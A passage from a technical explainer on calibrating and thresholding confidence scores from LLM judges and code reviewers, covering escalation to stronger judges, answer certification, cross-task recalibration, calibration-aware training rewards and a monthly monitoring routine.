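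p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a false alarm wastes 15 minutes and a real finding saves an hour, C is 1, B is 4 and the threshold is 20%. Findings scored 95 and 85 should be reported because their probabilities, 45% and 25%, are above the threshold, but those scored 70 and 50 should not.

| Lowest score reported | Real findings | False findings | Net value (4 × real − false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 180 | 220 | 500 |
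| 85 | 255 | 445 | 575 |
| 70 | 290 | 610 | 550 |
| 50 | 300 | 700 | 500 |

A user who compared the uncorrected scores with the 20% threshold would report every finding and get 500 instead of 575. At these costs, the best cut-off is one where nearly two in three reports are false. If a false alarm cost as much as a real finding saved, the threshold would be 50% and no finding would reach it.

The benefit of catching a problem depends on how serious it is. If catching a security hole does 99 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, even a 1% chance justifies a report. Keeping severity separate from confidence makes this calculation possible. The formula also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but the four-hundredth may do far more than the first, because programmers stop reading the reports. The threshold should then be higher.

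The same rule applies after a further check. If a finding scored 50 passed the hypothetical verifier, which passes 90% of real findings and 20% of false ones, the probability that it is real would rise from 10% to 33%. Every finding that passed would clear the threshold, and the net value would be 940, minus the cost of running the verifier.

### Accepting confident verdicts and passing on the rest

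A system can also pass doubtful verdicts to a stronger model or a person. If a wrong verdict costs W, passing a verdict on costs E, and the second judge is always right, accepting a verdict is cheaper on average when its chance of being wrong is below E ÷ W. If an expert check costs $5 and a mistake costs $100, the system should accept verdicts that are more than 95% likely to be right. If the second judge is wrong on 3% of these cases, the cut-off drops to 92%.

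Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the cut-off so that the accepted verdicts come with a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human raters, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure then works through a few hundred verdicts that people have labelled:

1. Start with a strict cut-off and count the verdicts it accepts and how many of them are wrong.
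2. Calculate the highest error rate that is consistent with this count at 90% confidence.
3. If that rate is at most 10%, lower the cut-off and repeat. Stop at the first cut-off that fails and use the last one that passed.

If a cut-off accepts 100 labelled verdicts and five are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 9.1%, so the cut-off meets a 90% accuracy target, but it would fail with six wrong. Even with no errors, a 90% target requires at least 22 accepted verdicts, and a 99% target requires at least 230.

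In tests on pairs of summaries with a 90% target, Mistral-7B judged first, GPT-3.5 took the pairs Mistral-7B was unsure of, and GPT-4 took what was left. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs and met the target in 90.8% of splits. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 covered 89.6% of pairs but met the target in only 42.0% of splits. Choosing GPT-4's cut-off from the observed error rate, without the allowance for chance in step 2, met the target in 47.5% of splits.

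The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation, using answers from models absent from the labelled set, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. A new codebase could be a much bigger change. The guarantee also covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong. It applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole, so the rate of agreement could be far lower for one kind of finding.

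The procedure also relies on the error rate rising steadily as the cut-off falls, and *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) warns that this may not happen in practice. If the user fixed the list of cut-offs in advance, they mainly lose coverage, because the procedure stops at the first failure even when a lower cut-off would have passed. No procedure can achieve higher precision than the score allows. In the invented example, 55% of findings scored 95 are false, so with a 90% target the system would accept nothing.

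### A cheap judge that hands over its doubtful cases

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with recent models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. It costs less than 0.5% as much as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers accepted JEV's verdict if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. They chose that cut-off using 96 labelled pairs of answers before looking at the test data.

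| Test pairs | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Share passed on | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |

The combination can beat GPT-6 because the two judges make different mistakes. The pairs that JEV passed on included 85% of its errors.

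The same rule failed with a different second judge. For GPT-5.6 Sol it chose a cut-off of 0.7, which lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points compared with using GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a stricter rule. For each labelled case, the analyst records d, which is 1 if only the combined system is right, −1 if only the second judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A cut-off qualifies if

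mean of d − 1.645 × (standard deviation of d) ÷ √n ≥ −0.02

where n is the number of labelled cases. In simulations with about 100 labels, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Choosing a separate cut-off for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

The team then ran the stricter rule live on 570 new pairs, with 100 labelled pairs for each of two sets of problems. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the new pairs and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The rule set cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.99 and passed 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. It matched GPT-6's accuracy but cut the cost by only a quarter. When the first judge is weak, a sound cut-off mainly protects accuracy and saves little money.

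A cut-off can't catch the first judge's errors when the judge is confident in them. Among verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9, JEV's error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborately written, and 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborately written. On general answers judged without reference text, its average confidence was 0.91, but its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

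### Certifying an answer or declining it

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) replaces the score with a yes-or-no decision. A model solved expert-level problems, mostly in mathematics, and then rewrote each solution as a series of small steps. Every step needed a citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem to justify it. Separate model judges checked the steps, and the system certified an answer only if every step passed, with some allowance for pedantic objections and standard conventions.

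The system certified answers to 105 of 185 problems, and 96 of those answers (91.4%, interval 84.5% to 95.4%) strictly matched the answer key. The solver's first answers were right on 83.8% of the 185 problems, including 58 of the 80 that the system declined, so a refusal is weak evidence of an error. The system certified answers to 63% of the problems where the first answer was right and 27% of those where it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

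A plain confidence score did as well as the step-by-step method. When Claude Opus scored each answer as a whole and the researchers kept the top 105, 97 were right, compared with 98 for a GPT-5.5 system. But the step-by-step method shared only two errors with Opus, and of the 77 answers that both accepted, 74 were right (96.1%). The step-by-step method was also better at catching planted hidden assumptions, finding 29 of 32, compared with 20 for a single overall judgement.

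Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" precision of 100%, which counts all nine mismatches with the answer key as defensible. The strict figure of 91.4% is safer, because their panel of four model judges sided with the key on one of the nine and with *Theoria* on two, and reached no clear verdict on the other six.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with smaller open models, compared certification with eight-run voting that produced about as much text. Both methods answered 35% of a set of science questions. Precision was 87.6% for certification and 82.9% for voting, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended without any judge seeing the argument, because the model had failed to write it in the required format. A system that declines to answer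 should therefore record why, since a formatting failure isn't evidence against the answer.

### A confidence filter at Amazon

*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rules to detect attacks on web servers, and a filter for those rules that Amazon Web Services has used since August 2025. A rule that is too broad would mark ordinary users as attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimates the chance that a rule misses attacks and the chance that it reacts to something merely correlated with the attack. The system subtracts each estimate from 1 to get a sensitivity score and a specificity score. It sends the rule back for rewriting if sensitivity is below 0.5 or specificity is below 0.7.

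To test whether the scores predicted which rules were right, the team multiplied them to get one confidence score for each of 100 generated rules and drew a reliability diagram. A rule counted as right if more than 70% of the internet addresses it matched in real traffic already had a record of malicious activity. The ECE was 0.17 and the AUROC 0.75. With 100 rules, chance can account for a good part of that ECE. The labels also test only half of the score, because matching known attackers shows that a rule is precise but gives little information about the attacks it misses.

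In a comparison on 50 vulnerabilities, adding the scores cut false positives by 67% and left the number of good rules unchanged. But the system also started giving the judge's objections to the model that rewrites the rules, which may explain some of the improvement. In an earlier design, the model rated its own rule while writing it, but those ratings always fell between 0.7 and 0.9 and didn't separate good rules from bad ones. Asking for the probability of a specific flaw worked better than asking whether the rule was correct.

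### Using a correction on another task

A team that has fitted a correction to labels from one project may want to reuse it on the next. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this kind of reuse with eight small open models judging answers in eight areas, including mathematics, reading, coding and summaries. For each model, they fitted a correction on 24 labelled answers from one area and applied it to another, which gave 448 combinations. Before correction, the Brier score averaged 0.414.

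| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another area | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |

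Platt scaling did much better with 16 labels from the new area than with 24 from another, so sample size can't explain all of the harm from using another area's labels. The tiny samples did cause some of it, because a fifth of the Platt fits gave nearly every score the same probability.

Borrowed corrections may harm better judges more, since their scores have less room for improvement. Among four stronger open models, borrowed Platt scaling made 55% of cases worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 local labels lowered it by the same amount.

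The difference in accuracy between the two areas was a poor predictor of whether a correction would fail. The correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases alone, unless it makes assumptions about how the tasks are related.

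One such assumption is that only the base rate has changed, and that real findings and false findings each get the same spread of scores as before. The odds of each finding being real then change in proportion to the odds of the base rate. If the base rate in the invented example fell from 30% to 3%, a finding with a score of 95 would have a 5.6% chance of being real instead of 45%, and no finding would clear the 20% threshold. The assumption is risky. Afrin and Shihab tried a version of this adjustment that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores, and it made 49% of cases worse.

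Recalibrating with labels from the right task can still make probabilities worse if there are too few labels. Li and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to JEV separately on three benchmarks, using small labelled sets. On new cases from the same benchmarks, this improved the probabilities for one benchmark and worsened them for the other two.

A correction therefore needs refitting when any of these change:

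- the reviewer's model or the verifier's, including silent updates by the provider
- the prompt, the scoring rubric or the amount of reasoning
- the project, the programming language or the mix of findings
- the standard by which people label a finding as real

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to give better scores. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs them nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with its answer and used the reward

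reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p, and it then equals p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty lacks this second property. Under that penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

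The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining information from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other datasets | AUROC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
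| Ordinary reward, with a second model trained to score the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward lowered accuracy by about one point on the training task and not at all on the other datasets. It improved both ranking and calibration, whereas a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can improve only calibration. But ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, so a user would still need labels from their own data. On the training task, the probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers slightly better than the trained confidence (0.72), so correcting those probabilities might have been enough there. In a mathematics version, a short warm-up on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty gave the best calibration but considerably lowered accuracy on other subjects.

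Other teams are developing the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats confidence as a bet on the answer, with a high reward for confident right answers and the largest penalty for confident wrong ones. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), TypeSafe trained JEV with an unpublished method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. JEV still needed cut-offs that ranged from 0.9 to 0.99 depending on the material, so this kind of training doesn't replace a locally chosen threshold.

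### A monitoring routine

A correction can go out of date without anyone noticing, since the scores look the same as before. This routine would suit a team that runs a code reviewer and can label about 150 findings a month:

1. Log the raw score, the corrected probability, the kind of finding, and the versions of the model and prompt for every finding, including those the threshold drops. If the system declined to give a verdict, log the reason.
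2. Each month, draw 100 reported findings and 50 dropped ones at random. Have someone label them without seeing the scores.
3. Add up the corrected probabilities of the reported sample and compare the total with the number that were real. At the example's threshold, 100 reported findings should include about 36 real ones, and anything from 28 to 45 could be chance. If only 22 are real, refit the correction.
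4. Do the same for the dropped sample. If too many are real, the threshold is discarding findings that are worth reporting.
5. Track how often each score appears. If the share of 95s suddenly doubles, label a new sample at once. A stable pattern doesn't show that the correction still works, because the scores can stay the same while the share of real findings changes.
6. Keep a fixed set of labelled findings and rerun the scorer on it every week and after each announced model update. The material hasn't changed, so a clear change in the scores points to the model or the prompt.
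7. After any refit, test the new correction on labels that it hasn't used, and recalculate the threshold if the costs have changed.
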